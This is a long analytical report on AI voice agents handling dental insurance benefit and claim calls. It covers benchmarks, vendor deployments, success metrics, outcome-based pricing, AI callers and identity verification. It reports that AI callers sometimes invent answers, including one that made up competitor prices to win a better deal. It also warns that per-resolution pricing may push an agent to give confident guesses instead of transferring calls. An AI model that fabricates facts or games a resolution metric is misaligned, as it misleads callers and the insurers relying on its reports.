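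Voice agents also fell well short of perfect scores in other tests. ServiceNow, which sells business software, built one with 213 scenarios from airlines, IT support and healthcare staffing (*EVA-Bench Data 2.0*). Grok Voice 3.0 had the best accuracy, at 74%, according to Riley (2026) in SiliconANGLE. In August, *DuplexWorld* (2026) tested voice agents in six simulated settings, and no agent completed more than 67.4% of the tasks in any setting.

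Agents do much better with human callers and simpler tasks. In Artificial Analysis' Speech Agent Arena, paid participants phone two agents, without knowing which models the agents use, for tasks such as ordering a takeaway or booking a dental check-up. By November, Grok Voice 3.0 had completed the requested action in 94.8% of the calls that counted. The scores are imprecise, and the margins of error for several lower-ranked models span ten points or more.

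The model that participants liked best in August completed only 74.6% of its tasks. Artificial Analysis noticed in its results that some calls sounded successful when they were not, and this may have been true of some of that model's calls. A satisfaction survey of dental offices could therefore miss many wrong answers.

### Why the scores do not transfer directly to dental calls

The τ-Voice scores above measure other companies' models, all given much the same general instructions, rather than a finished Sierra agent. Sierra can choose among models, add supervisors and tune the whole system for one job, so Guardian's agent could do better than the models alone.

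A benefit check may also be easier than the benchmark's tasks. It changes nothing in the insurer's records, while a τ-Voice customer may request several changes in one call and then reconsider. Agents can do far better on simple tasks than on complicated ones. Google's Gemini 3.8 Live completed 93.2% of its tasks with human callers in the Arena, but only 30.1% on τ-Voice. Dental office employees also make these calls regularly and usually have the patient's details in front of them.

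But a narrower task still leaves some difficulties. In *Benchmarking Voice Agents in the Wild*, Ray attributed 94.8% of failures to problems with general conversational skills, not industry knowledge. A dental agent still has to hear an ID correctly and remember the caller's second question while answering the first.

Real calls could also be harder than simulated ones. A front desk can be noisy, and an employee may ask about three patients in one call. In the March tests, accents alone reduced the share of completed shop tasks by 10 percentage points on average. xAI's model lost 18 points and Google's only one, so how well an agent serves callers with accents could depend on the model. These figures are rough because the accents were computer-generated. The simulated callers were also more patient than real people.

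τ-Voice grades agents partly by comparing the database's final state with the correct one. A benefit check leaves the database unchanged, so this comparison would not catch an agent that invented the coverage percentage for a crown. The benchmark also checks some of what agents tell callers, and a test for Guardian would have to rely mainly on that kind of check.

Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* describes a test closer to the identity check. An agent phones a customer to collect one missing detail, such as a name, date or code. It passes only if it gets the detail right three times, once on an ordinary line, once on a very noisy line and once with heavily distorted speech.

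### What a small error rate means for a million calls

Accuracy is probably a bigger concern than the number of calls. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business, uses Grok Voice for about 20,000 customer calls a day, according to Riley. That is roughly seven times Guardian's volume. But if even 1% of Guardian's calls ended with a wrong answer, that would be 10,000 wrong answers a year, or about 40 every working day.

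The effect of a 1% error rate also depends on whether it applies to calls or to individual facts. The crown call involves about ten facts, from whether the cover is active to the date of the last crown. If the agent got each fact right 99% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would get all ten right in about 90% of calls (0.99^10). Around 96,000 of the million calls a year would then contain at least one error. Many of these errors would be harmless, but missing a replacement limit would cost the patient in the earlier example $575.

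Guardian's employees make mistakes too, but the company has not published how often, so outsiders can't tell whether a 1% error rate would be better or worse than the current service. Software errors can also be more consistent than human ones. If the agent has the wrong waiting period for one employer's plan, it may give the same wrong answer to every office that asks, although Guardian could then correct it for all of them at once.

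Guardian could measure the error rate far more precisely than is possible with a benchmark of a few hundred tasks. If reviewers checked 300 randomly chosen calls and found no errors, Guardian could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%, because an agent with a 1% error rate would handle 300 calls without a mistake only about 5% of the time. At full volume, Guardian would receive 300 calls in less than an hour.

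## Earlier deployments at Cigna, eHealth and Sammons, and what counts as a resolved call

Guardian has published no results from its Sierra agent, so the nearest evidence comes from three companies that already use AI agents on the phone. Cigna, a health insurer, also buys its agent from Sierra. Sammons Financial Group, which sells life insurance and annuities, uses Salesforce's software to answer questions about existing cases, a task similar to handling Guardian's claim status calls. eHealth, an online marketplace for other companies' health plans, has published the most about what callers did after their calls. All the figures come from these companies or their software vendors, who chose what to release.

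### Cigna

Cigna's agent went live in eight weeks and cut the time needed to confirm a patient's identity by 80%, according to Sierra's *Certified FedRAMP® High*, a blog post about selling to US government agencies. Sierra's co-founder, Clay Bavor, later said that the eight weeks began with Cigna's first conversation with Sierra, according to Health Data Management's *Sierra says an AI agent doubled mammogram bookings* (2026). The eight weeks therefore included the sales talks as well as the technical work.

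The 80% reduction is harder to interpret because Sierra does not say how long the identity check took before. If it took 60 seconds, it now takes 12, which saves a tenth of an eight-minute call. That would be a modest gain for an office that had already spent twenty minutes on hold. The figure also doesn't measure accuracy, and the identity check was where voice agents most often got stuck in Sierra's benchmark tests. Sierra does not report how often Cigna's agent identified the right patient, or how many callers failed the check.

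Sierra's post also leaves out the number of calls, what callers asked and the share who got what they needed. Health Data Management pointed out that the figures cover how quickly Cigna launched the agent and how it handles calls, but not whether anyone's claim was resolved.

*How Cigna's AI chief is investing in the technology to cut costs* (Kell, 2026) reports no results for Cigna's Sierra agent, though Cigna's head of AI, Katya Andresen, said in an interview for the article that Cigna had worked closely with Sierra on its plans for the product. The article does give results for other projects, such as a messaging campaign after which more than 80% of the patients it targeted chose a cheaper drug. It also describes a search tool that helps Cigna's call centre employees answer questions about whether a policy covers a treatment. Dental offices ask a similar question when they call about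 a crown, but with this tool a person still gives the answer. Cigna also has an assistant in its mobile app that answers patients directly.

Blue Shield of California, another health insurer, started with a Sierra voice agent for a single large employer, according to Sierra. Guardian could also start with one employer's dental plan. It would then have only one set of waiting periods and replacement limits to test before adding more.

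### Sammons

Sammons receives 2 million service calls a year, according to *Sammons Financial Group gives callers on-demand account support with Agentforce* (2026), a customer story Salesforce published to promote its software. About 800,000 of these go to two contact centres, one for life insurance and one for annuities. The AI agent works in both and took its first call 11 weeks after the project began.

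The agent answers questions about a policy's current value and the status of an existing request, such as when an annuity withdrawal will go through. Sammons chose these questions because they were the two most common reasons for calling. The phone menu sends only callers with these questions to the agent, which passes them to an employee if they ask about anything else.

Even so, the agent takes only about 1,000 calls a week, or 52,000 a year, which is 6.5% of the calls to the two centres. Salesforce reports that 60% of calls are "resolved without a rep". This must mean 60% of the agent's own calls, since 60% of all calls to the two centres would be 480,000 a year. The agent therefore finishes roughly 31,000 calls a year without help, or about 4% of the centres' total.

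Salesforce says the agent saved employees more than 92,000 minutes in the first six months, or about 59 hours a week across two contact centres. If the agent had already been taking 1,000 calls a week and finishing 60% of them, it would have saved about six minutes per finished call, a believable length for a simple status question.

Salesforce doesn't explain why the share is so low after at least six months. Sammons may have limited the number of calls on purpose, or many callers may combine a simple question with a harder one. Guardian's million calls a year would be about 19 times the volume at Sammons, and a benefit check involves more plan rules than reading out a policy's value. The Sammons case supports the claim that an insurer can launch such an agent within three months, but it offers much less support for the idea that the agent will quickly take over most of the calls.

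Sammons also uses AI to check call quality. The software grades every call on seven points, whereas employees used to review 3% of calls. Salesforce reports how many calls the software checks but not their scores, and gives no figures for caller satisfaction, wrong answers or repeat callers.

### eHealth

eHealth mainly sells Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run alternative to the US government's health insurance for older people. Most of its customers call during a 54-day enrolment period each autumn. The company used to hire and train hundreds of people for it within weeks, and callers could still wait for hours, according to destinationCRM's *eHealth Gives Callers the Regal Treatment*.

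eHealth's voice agent, Alice, runs on software from a company called Regal. Its original job was to screen callers: it collected their details, made a first check of whether they were eligible, read out the required legal statements and transferred them to a licensed adviser, who helped them choose a plan.

eHealth started looking for software in 2024 and began a limited pilot in February 2025, on calls that came in after hours. By the end of April it was also testing the agent during business hours, according to eHealth (2025). That autumn it used the agent "at scale" during the enrolment period, as eHealth (2026) told investors, and by November the agent was also answering service calls from people who had already enrolled. Vartabedian (2026), in *A health insurance agency’s journey from pilot to full-time voice AI agent*, described it in October 2026 as a full-time agent.

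eHealth therefore took about eight months to go from pilot to large-scale use, far longer than Cigna and Sammons took to launch. If Guardian's first calls came between early December and mid-January and it then expanded at eHealth's pace, it would reach full volume in August or September 2027. Guardian might need less time, because voice models have improved a great deal since early 2025.

eHealth needed part of those eight months to fix the agent. The early versions concentrated on efficiency and performed poorly, as eHealth's Atul Kumar explained in MedCity News' *Empathy Meets Efficiency* (2025). The company made the agent more patient, and it now expresses sympathy when a caller reports that a spouse has died. eHealth also shortened the legal statements and moved them later in the call, because callers were hanging up.

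Dental office employees probably care more about getting a complete answer quickly than about sympathy. Kumar also said that voice agents sometimes read a ZIP code as one large number, or say a phone number too fast for the caller to write down. If an agent did the same with a reference number or the amount left under the annual maximum, the office could write down the wrong figure even though the agent had given the correct one.

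eHealth has compared the agent with its human screeners three times:

| What eHealth measured | Published | AI agent | Human screeners | AI agent's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Callers interested in buying a plan, after-hours pilot | April 2025 | 34.5% | 18.5% | 86% |
| Callers interested in buying a plan, after hours | November 2025 | 30.9% | 24.4% | 27% |
| Callers who enrolled in a plan | February 2026 | 24.8% | 22.3% | 11% |

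The November figures come from eHealth (2025) and the enrolment figures from eHealth's *Open Enrollment Recap* (2026). The agent's lead is much smaller for enrolment than for interest, and enrolment is the result that matters to eHealth's business. Regal's *eHealth Elevates the Medicare Experience* correctly describes the 27% as an increase in "purchase interest", but destinationCRM calls it a higher "purchase rate", which could be mistaken for enrolment.

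Even the 11% may not be due to the agent. eHealth doesn't say that it assigned callers at random, and people who phone at night may differ from those who phone at noon. The human screeners' rate rose by about 6 percentage points between April and November, almost as much as the gap between them and the agent in November. A licensed adviser also spoke to callers before they enrolled, whoever had screened them. The fairest reading is that the agent screened callers about as well as people did and solved eHealth's main problem, which was getting every call answered.

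Regal mentions that eHealth manages thousands of calls a day, but neither company has said how many of them the agent takes.

### Four measures of a successful call

eHealth's figures changed with the thing it measured, and the same would be true at Guardian. Containment is the share of calls that end without a human employee, whether or not the caller's problem was solved. Resolution is the share that end with the problem solved, by whatever definition the contract uses. Satisfaction is the caller's own opinion of the call. Beyond these is the later result the caller wanted, such as a paid claim or a bill that matches the quote.

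Containment is the easiest to measure, because the phone system records every transfer. But a caller who gives up and hangs up also counts as contained, as does one who gets a correct answer that doesn't solve their problem. When eHealth's customers ask about a bill, for example, the agent gives them the phone number of their health plan. As a marketplace, eHealth may have nothing better to offer, but the caller still has to make another call. When a caller asks eHealth to stop phoning, the agent can start the removal itself. That gets the caller closer to what they wanted, yet both calls count equally as contained.

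For some calls, a lower containment rate is better. eHealth's screening calls succeed when the agent transfers a suitable customer to an adviser, so a perfect screening agent would have a low containment rate. Regal says eHealth improved both its "transfer and containment rates", but gives no figure for either.

The 60% resolution rate that Salesforce reports for Sammons may also be closer to a containment rate. Salesforce does not define "resolved" or give a count of repeat calls, so outsiders cannot tell how many of those callers had to phone again.

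A claim status call shows how far the four measures can diverge. Health Data Management gives the example of a caller who learns, correctly, that a claim is pending, but not whether the insurer needs more documents. Suppose that caller works at a dental office, and Guardian is waiting for an X-ray that the office forgot to attach:

| Measure | Result of the call |
|---|---|
| Containment | Success, because no employee took part |
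| Resolution | Success if the contract asks only for the correct status, failure if the office must also learn what to send |
| Satisfaction | Probably good, since the answer was quick and polite |
| Later result | Failure, because the claim stays unpaid until the office sends the X-ray |

If Guardian's claims system records why a claim is pending, the agent could read out the reason along with the status and tell the office where to send the X-ray. If the system doesn't record the reason, the agent should transfer the call to someone who can find out. An agent that did neither could still have a high containment rate.

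Satisfaction scores have a similar weakness. The share of eHealth's callers who rated their experience "exceptional" rose from 60% in April 2025 to 77% in November, which suggests the changes to the agent helped. But eHealth did not publish the human screeners' ratings or say how many callers responded. Also, a dental office employee who rates a call right after it ends cannot yet know whether the answer was right.

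Patients and dental offices care most about the later result, but it takes the longest to measure. Bavor said a Sierra agent had doubled the number of mammograms patients booked through an outreach campaign. In Bavor's example, the agent contacted a patient who was overdue for screening, asked when they were free, checked three nearby clinics, and followed up with an appointment and reminders. Bavor did not name the healthcare provider or say how many patients had the mammogram.

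Completed screenings could have grown much less than bookings. Suppose 100 patients used to book and 80 attended, and now 200 book and 120 attend. Bookings have doubled, but screenings have risen by only half. This could happen if the extra patients were less committed, or if the agent booked them into clinics their insurance didn't cover. Health Data Management suggested that providers count how many patients were eligible, how many the agent reached, how many accepted an appointment and how many had the exam.

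For Guardian, the equivalent of a completed mammogram is a claim that it pays as the agent said it would. Guardian could check this in its records.

### How outcome-based pricing works

The choice of measure also affects what the customer pays. Software companies have traditionally charged per user, or "seat", while cloud computing companies usually charge for usage, such as units of computing. Under outcome-based pricing, the customer pays when the software achieves an agreed result. "If and only if that happens, is there a charge," Bavor said in November. Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* gives the examples of a resolved support conversation and a customer the agent persuades not to cancel.

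Sierra is less absolute in writing, where it says that unresolved calls and calls the agent hands to a person are free "in most cases". It may charge for every conversation, whatever the result, when an agent only greets and routes callers. Sierra's *Outcomemaxxing* (2026) also acknowledges that the company does some "consumption-style work". Some Sierra customers may therefore not pay only for outcomes.

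Bain's *AI Pricing* found that only about 10% of the companies it studied based their AI charges on outcomes. About 55% charged for output, meaning completed pieces of work, and 35% for effort, such as computing. Bain considers customer support the one field where outcome-based pricing has become established, because both sides can see whether a conversation was resolved and whether the software resolved it. Even there, vendors find the contracts slow to negotiate and the results hard to bill. According to Salesforce Ben, Salesforce now offers pay-per-resolution pricing for its Help Agent, the product Sammons uses. Salesforce doesn't say in its account of the Sammons project how Sammons pays.

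Sierra argues that this kind of pricing gives the vendor and the customer the same interests. A vendor that charges by the minute earns more from slow calls, and one that charges per seat earns less if its AI lets the customer employ fewer people. A vendor that earns nothing from failed calls has to absorb their cost, so it has a reason to keep improving the agent after launch. The customer also doesn't have to worry about which model the vendor uses or how much computing a difficult call needs.

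This is a good argument, and outcome-based pricing is probably better for the customer than paying by the minute. But the vendor is paid for whatever the contract counts as resolved, which may not be what the caller needed. If telling a caller that a claim is "pending" counts, the vendor gets the same payment whether or not the agent mentions the missing X-ray. Finding out why the claim is pending might require another connection to the claims system, which the vendor would have to build for no extra income.

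Bain suggests asking who bears the risk of poor quality. If the customer pays for work that turns out to be useless, it has bought an output, whatever the contract calls it. By that test, a correct but incomplete answer about a claim is an output. The SaaS CFO's *How to Build Outcome-Based Pricing* criticizes some companies for labeling ordinary usage charges "outcome-based."

If the vendor earns nothing when an employee takes over a call, it has a financial reason to keep the caller with the AI agent longer, even when the question needs a person. A dental office with an unusual case might then get a confident guess instead of a transfer. Paying the vendor for every handoff would instead encourage it to transfer calls the agent could have finished.

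Sierra replies that it has no incentive to exploit a loose definition, because it loses customers if it does not deliver. That is true when a customer can see the problem. A customer that looks only at the number of resolved calls on its invoice may not notice, and even if it does, a multi-year contract can delay it from leaving.

### What a billed resolution can really cost

A loose definition of a resolved call can overstate how many problems an AI agent solves. For example, a hypothetical insurer sends 10,000 calls to an agent and pays $1 for each resolved call. The agent transfers 2,000 callers to employees, and another 1,000 hang up before they get an answer. The vendor bills the remaining 7,000 calls as resolved, for $7,000. Within two weeks, 700 of those 7,000 callers ring back with the same problem, so the agent solved 6,300 problems.

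| What the insurer counts | Calls | Share of all calls | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that ended without an employee | 8,000 | 80% | $0.88 |
| Calls billed as resolved | 7,000 | 70% | $1.00 |
| Problems solved on the first call | 6,300 | 63% | $1.11 |

The insurer pays $7,000 ÷ 6,300, or about $1.11, for each problem solved, which is 11% above the billed price. In general, if *p* is the price of a resolved call and *r* is the share of billed callers who ring back with the same problem, then:

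cost per problem solved = p ÷ (1 − r)

The cost grows faster than the share of repeat callers. When 10% of callers are repeat callers, the cost is 11% above the price. At 20% it is 25% above, and at 30% it is 43% above.

This calculation leaves out the cost of the second call. If employees take the 700 repeat calls and solve them all, at an invented cost of $5 each, the insurer spends another $3,500. That brings its total to $10,500 for 7,000 solved problems, or $1.50 each. If the agent instead takes the repeat calls, solves them all and bills for them, the insurer pays $7,700, or $1.10 per problem, and the vendor earns more than if it had solved them the first time. The 700 callers also lose time, which isn't billed to anyone.

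Repeat calls reveal only the failures that callers notice. Suppose another 300 offices got a wrong answer about a patient's benefits and believed it. They would have no reason to call back, and the number of problems actually solved would be 6,000, at a cost of about $1.17 each. For benefit verification, these errors may matter more than the repeat calls, because the patient discovers them on a bill.

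### Contract terms that would help

Guardian's payment terms are undisclosed, so its contract may already deal with these problems. The SaaS CFO lists what any such contract has to settle, including what counts as the outcome and what does not, how the vendor proves that it happened, and how the customer can check the invoice.

The most direct way to correct for repeat calls is a repeat-call window, in which the vendor refunds the first charge if the same problem comes back within a set number of days. In the example, a window that caught all 700 repeat calls would cut the bill to $6,300 and bring the cost per problem solved back to $1.

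To identify repeat dental calls, the software would have to match the patient and the procedure, or the claim number. A matching phone number wouldn't be enough, because one office may call about several patients in a morning. The software would also have to allow for legitimate repeats, such as a second eligibility check just before the visit. It would need to count repeat calls that employees answer, or the vendor would avoid the refund whenever a frustrated caller called back and asked for a person.

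The length of the window matters too. A two-week window might catch a second call from someone who forgot to ask about the waiting period, but it would miss one from an office that is told a claim is pending and waits a month to call again. For claim status, the contract could keep the window open until Guardian pays or denies the claim.

A repeat-call window would not catch the 300 offices that believed a wrong answer. To cover those calls, the contract could define a complete answer. For example, a call about a crown might count as resolved only if the agent gave the percentage covered and every limit on payment. The insurer could then check a random sample of answers against its records, and later against the claims it paid. If 3% of the sample was wrong, the vendor would refund 3% of its charges.

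Vendors can fairly object to some of these terms because a repeat call or a wrong answer is not always the agent's fault. The insurer's records may have been out of date, or another dentist's claim may have used up the patient's maximum after the call. Sierra warns that outcome-based pricing leads to "endless debate" when nobody can clearly attribute the result to the software.

The two sides could avoid arguing over individual calls by comparing the agent with the insurer's employees. If 8% of callers helped by employees call back with the same problem, compared with 10% of those helped by the agent, the vendor would owe a refund only for the extra 2 percentage points. The insurer would have to measure its employees' rate before the agent takes over, while they still answer the full range of calls, because afterwards employees would mostly get the difficult ones, which would make the agent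 look better by comparison.

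## AI callers from dental offices and how insurers respond

Some of the calls that Sierra's agent answers for Guardian may come from other AI agents. On 9 October 2026, Insurance Business reported that Guardian's technology chief had warned that AI agents were already calling insurers. This was presumably Steve Rullo, whom Guardian Life's *Steve Rullo* lists as chief digital and technology officer. Guardian therefore knew about AI callers before it announced that an AI agent would answer its phones.

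Some AI agents call insurers for consumers who are shopping for cover, according to Hinton (2026), in *When An AI Agent Calls Your Insurer, Who Sent It?* Others call for dental offices, or for the billing firms that offices hire, to ask about benefits and claim status. This second group is more relevant here because Guardian is giving Sierra calls about those same two subjects.

### How an office's AI caller works

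In the crown example, an employee of the dental office phoned the insurer. An AI caller follows much the same steps, though a well-designed one first checks whether it needs to phone. According to SuperDial's *Why Are Insurance Payors Starting to Reject AI Agent Calls?*, the company's software gathers what it can from insurers' data connections, billing systems and past claims, and phones only for what is missing.

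The software then dials the insurer, chooses the menu option for providers and enters the office's identification numbers, for example by generating the same tones as a phone keypad. It waits on hold until it detects a person speaking. The software can hold on dozens of calls at once, so waiting costs the office much less than when an employee does it one call at a time.

Once somebody answers, the caller says which office it represents and asks about details such as the deductible, the maximum and the percentage covered for crowns. It writes each answer into a separate field of the patient's record. SuperDial describes its records as structured and auditable, which should let a customer check later what the insurer said.

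Software that follows a fixed list can do better than a hurried employee because it asks about the replacement limit every time. In the earlier example, that question was worth $575 to the patient. But no list covers every plan. If Guardian's agent mentions that the plan pays only for the least expensive treatment that would work, a good caller asks which treatment that is instead of moving on to the next question.

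When an insurer leaves a question unanswered, the AI caller may invent an answer, as AI callers sometimes do. This is worse than leaving the field blank, because an invented date for the patient's last crown looks just like a real one. The AI Incident Database includes an account of an AI caller that phoned a company to ask for a better deal and cited lower competitor prices it had invented. An office could reduce this risk by keeping the call transcript and accepting only answers that appear in it.

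### Why some insurers reject AI callers

Some insurers have started to refuse AI calls, according to SuperDial, which sells AI callers. The worst of these callers get lost in phone menus, fail to understand the answers and drag out calls that should take a few minutes. SuperDial benefits if customers blame its rivals' software, and it doesn't name the insurers or say how many calls they refuse. But the complaint is plausible, because slow callers reduce the number of calls an insurer can answer.

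Suppose an insurer has 100 employees and each call lasts eight minutes. They can answer 750 calls an hour. If a tenth of the calls come from AI callers and last 24 minutes each, the average rises to 9.6 minutes and the employees can answer only 625 calls an hour. Everybody else waits longer, including offices where a person still makes the call. AI callers can also hold indefinitely through waits that make people hang up.

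SuperDial replies that insurers still accept its calls, and in growing numbers. It tells them how many calls to expect and always phones from recognisable numbers. It also says its technology has shortened benefit verification calls by a third or more in several cases, but not how many calls this claim is based on. A cut of one third would reduce an eight-minute call to just over five minutes. Giving insurers advance notice and calling from recognisable numbers are sensible practices, and an insurer could require them of every company that makes AI calls.

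An insurer that wants to refuse AI callers has to recognise them first, which call centre employees find increasingly hard, according to the AI Incident Database. Reality Defender warned in AI Foundation's *The Agentic Caller Always Rings at Scale* (2026) that AI callers get past traditional fraud detection because they choose the right menu options and answer security questions correctly. Reality Defender sells software for detecting artificial voices, so it has an interest in the warning. Such software can also be wrong, and an insurer that relied on it might hang up on a dental office's human employee.

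Sierra's agent can take many calls at once, which would relieve much of the pressure on staff. A 24-minute call would still use computing and phone time, but it would no longer keep an employee from the next caller. Guardian would then have reason to turn away an AI caller only if it doubted who sent it.

### Proving who sent the caller

Jamie Cuffe, the founder of Pace, which sells AI agents to insurers, told Hinton that an insurer has to verify an AI caller's identity (whom it represents) and its authority (what that person or company has allowed it to do). Cuffe said knowing the policy details may help establish identity but doesn't necessarily establish authority.

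A dentist may authorize a call indirectly, by hiring a billing firm that buys an AI caller from a software company. The insurer hears only a voice giving the office's numbers and the patient's details. The office's national provider identifier proves very little, because anyone can look it up in a public directory. The patient's date of birth and subscriber ID are harder to get, but anyone who has them can read them out as convincingly as the dentist's office can.

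Human impostors have always been able to do this. Cuffe also noted that outside parties, such as brokers and relatives, have long phoned insurers on other people's behalf. But AI makes it easy for an impostor to try thousands of times. An insurer could limit the damage by watching for unusual patterns, such as one office asking about patients who have never filed a claim from it, although many of those would be genuine new patients.

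Hinton cites reports that at least five large American banks block outside AI agents from customer accounts and that the brokerage Charles Schwab is stopping Muse, Meta's AI agent, from moving money. By contrast, Zocdoc, an online service for booking medical appointments, has invited AI agents to book for patients. Hughes (2026) reported in *Zocdoc invites AI agents to book appointments on behalf of patients* that Zocdoc's chief executive, Oliver Kharraz, called this a "contrarian move".

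The two responses make sense because a fraudulent transfer can empty an account, while a patient can cancel an unwanted appointment. The risk of a benefit check is somewhere in between. The check moves no money, but an insurer can't take back health information after disclosing it.

Guardian could accept calls from AI callers that it has registered. For example, an office could register its AI caller through Guardian's web portal and receive a code that works only for that office and only for benefit and claim questions. If the office changed software companies, Guardian would cancel the code. The code would identify the caller more reliably than a phone number, which a caller can fake.

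A digital signature, which lets software prove mathematically who issued a message, would be even stronger. But Hinton cites a finding by the security company Arkose Labs that only 2.3% of legitimate agent sessions had a verified signature. Cuffe expects registered identities and signatures to help eventually, but doesn't consider them a substitute for the checks insurers need today.

### Guardian's own AI callers

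Guardian would find it awkward to object to AI callers in principle, because it uses SuperDial's AI callers to check its directory with dental offices, a process the industry calls "provider data attestation". An outdated directory can send members to the wrong address or to a dentist who has left the network. If a Santa Clara member got a crown from a dentist who had left the network, the plan's share would fall from 60% to 50%.

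SuperDial's undated announcement probably appeared between December 2025 and April 2026. A reference code at the end includes "02/2028", which may be an expiry date. If it is, and Guardian gave the text the two-year life common for insurers' promotional material, the companies announced the agreement around February 2026. Guardian would then have been using AI to make outgoing calls for months before its technology chief warned about incoming AI calls.

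Directory calls are easier than benefit calls because the office only has to confirm facts about itself, such as its address, without exchanging patient information. But they take up the time of the same front desk employees who wait on hold to ask insurers about benefits. SuperDial acknowledges that offices receive repeated verification requests when insurers' records fall out of date. An office that tires of these requests could have an AI agent answer them, which would put software on both ends of calls from insurers as well as calls to them.

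That would suit SuperDial, which calls insurers on behalf of healthcare offices and calls dental offices on behalf of Guardian. Its blog also promotes "AI to AI calling" to insurers as a way to save money.

### When both ends of the call are software

Suppose an office's AI caller asks Guardian's Sierra agent how much of a patient's maximum remains. Guardian's system returns $400, and the Sierra agent puts that amount into a spoken sentence. The office's agent transcribes the speech, extracts the amount and stores it in the patient's record. Since the information starts and ends as digital data, the speech in between mainly adds time and opportunities for error.

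A second agent adds its own errors to those of the first. If each agent handles each of the crown call's ten or so facts correctly 99% of the time, every fact reaches the patient's record intact in about 90% of calls with one agent and about 82% with two (0.99^20). An employee who takes notes can also make mistakes, so the second agent's error rate should be compared with that person's, which may be higher or lower than 1%.

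Two AI agents might mishear each other less often than an agent and a person would. The office's agent can speak clearly, with no drill in the background, and repeat every number as often as needed. If both agents read back each figure, they would catch many mishearings. The call would take longer, but nobody in the office would be waiting on the line.

Calls between machines also create a privacy problem. In My Social Practice's *Why Your AI Insurance Verification Might Be Costing You Patients (And Money)* (2025), the technology executive Jason Orgill discussed the limits of AI verification for dental offices. One concern it raises about "robots talking to robots" is that both systems may record the call and keep it to train their models, which leaves two more copies of the patient's information for criminals to steal. Some calls between people are recorded too, but typically only by the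 insurer. Guardian and the office could reduce the risk by deleting recordings once they have checked the answers.

When a dental office's AI agent asks a question that Guardian's agent can't answer, the call is transferred to an employee, who ends up explaining plan rules to the office's agent. This isn't the kind of work that Guardian's Michael Prestileo hoped to free employees for. Guardian could instead ask the office's agent to have a person call back or to send the question in writing.

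### Ways to skip the phone call

The obvious alternative to calling is the electronic 270/271 transaction, which costs much less than a manual check but lacks the detail described earlier, especially the patient's treatment history.

Another option is an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software request data directly from another's. Guardian already offers some. In August 2026, *Guardian's API push raises questions for brokers* (Bolivar, 2026) reported that Guardian had added APIs for member eligibility and policies to its connection with Rippling, whose software employers use to manage staff. Guardian was the first insurer to offer both through Rippling.

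This connection is for employers, so it doesn't give dental offices a new way to check coverage for a crown. It could still improve the answers they get, because if Guardian learns sooner that someone has left a job, it will tell fewer offices that a former employee is still covered.

Bolivar's article also shows why APIs are hard to rely on across an industry. Mutual of Omaha, another insurer, has built connections to different HR platforms, such as ADP and Employee Navigator, and for different tasks. The tasks an employer can automate therefore depend on which insurer and software it uses. A dental office deals with many insurers and would have the same problem if each designed its own API. The 270/271 format is less flexible, but it is the same for every insurer.

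| Method | Detail about a crown | Cost | Typical errors | How the insurer knows the office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone call between two AI agents | Anything Guardian's agent can look up | Several minutes of phone and computing time at both ends | Mishearings and invented answers, as well as outdated records | Numbers the caller says or types |
| 270/271 transaction | Set by the standard, often without limits or treatment history | Low for each check | Missing details and outdated records | Login details for the office's software or its data service |
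| Guardian API for dental offices (hypothetical) | Anything Guardian chooses to share | High to build, low for each check | Outdated records | An access key for each approved office |

Sierra is working on a different approach, the Personal Agent Protocol, or "Poppy", an open standard for how personal agents interact with businesses. Sierra and Meta announced it on 6 October 2026 and are developing it with Genesys, Instinct, Rocket, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart. Sierra published a draft on 9 October, along with 35 more partners, and released version 1.0 on 13 November. By then it was on for all Muse users and enabled for all Shopify merchants.

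The protocol could suit insurance questions better than a fixed format because it lets an agent ask follow-up questions. If the two agents exchange text instead of speech, they can't mishear tooth 13 as tooth 30. Guardian would presumably find the protocol easier to adopt than most insurers because it is a Sierra customer.

But Sierra designed the protocol for personal agents, which ask about their own users. A dental office's agent asks about hundreds of other people and must be authorized to get each person's information. Guardian's members might therefore use the protocol before their dentists do. A shared standard also doesn't force a company to trust an agent, as Charles Schwab's treatment of Muse shows.

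### Whether cheaper answers will mean more calls

Long hold times limit how often dental offices call insurers, because an office that expects to wait twenty minutes phones only when the answer matters. If Guardian's AI agent picks up at once and the office's own AI agent makes the call, the office has little reason not to ask about every patient.

*How AI Agents are Reshaping the Contact Centre* (Cuthbertson, 2026) argues that call centres plan their staffing around how much people can handle, and that this stops working when customers' AI assistants can contact several companies at once. Cuthbertson, who advises companies on customer service, calls the result "synthetic demand".

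Guardian's million benefit calls a year amount to only about one for every seven dental members, so call volume would grow about sevenfold if offices called once per member. Claim status calls could grow even faster, because an office that now phones once during a 30-day claim review could have its software phone every morning.

Prior authorization, in which a doctor has to get an insurer's approval before a treatment, provides some evidence. *The Battle of the Bots Comes to Prior Authorization* (Collins, 2026) says both sides already use AI for this. It cites a Peterson Health Technology Institute report based on workshops with senior people from health systems, insurers and technology companies. The report found that AI may lower the cost of prior authorization for individual organisations but had not lowered costs across the system. One healthcare provider complained in the report that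 "bots don't get tired of asking questions, so my review queue keeps growing."

Collins also interviewed Bradford Bichey, a nose and sinus specialist who noticed that insurers' requests for documents to justify past claims had risen from the usual five at a time to about 50. Bichey suspected that insurers were experimenting with AI, and responded by building an AI product that writes more thorough paperwork. This is one doctor's impression, but it shows how automation by insurers can lead doctors to automate too.

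Benefit verification should escalate less than this. A doctor and an insurer can disagree about whether a treatment is necessary, which gives each a reason to send more arguments, but there is no need to argue about whether a plan covers a replacement crown after five years. Once an office has the answer, it has no reason to ask again until something changes, such as the patient's remaining maximum.

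Calls therefore seem likely to increase, but only up to a point, and some of the extra calls would be useful. For example, a second check the day before a crown could show that another dentist's claim had used up the patient's maximum benefit. Daily calls about a claim that Guardian is still reviewing would help nobody, and Guardian could prevent most of them by offering to notify the office when the status changes.

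More calls could also offset the savings from automation. If each answer costs half as much but offices ask three times as often, Guardian's total bill rises by 50%. Guardian would need to track the cost per member as well as the cost per call to notice this.

### Whether data exchange will replace the calls

Data exchange is faster and more accurate than speech, and even companies that sell AI callers favour it. SuperDial says its software completes many checks electronically, without a phone call. Cuffe expects that agents may eventually communicate through secure digital protocols instead of the phone.

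Dental offices have been able to check eligibility electronically for years, through the 270/271 transaction, but they still phone, partly because phoning works with every insurer and needs no agreement on formats. AI callers strengthen this advantage, since an office can now automate its calls without waiting for any insurer to improve its data. If phoning becomes easy for both offices and insurers, they will have less reason to fix the electronic replies.

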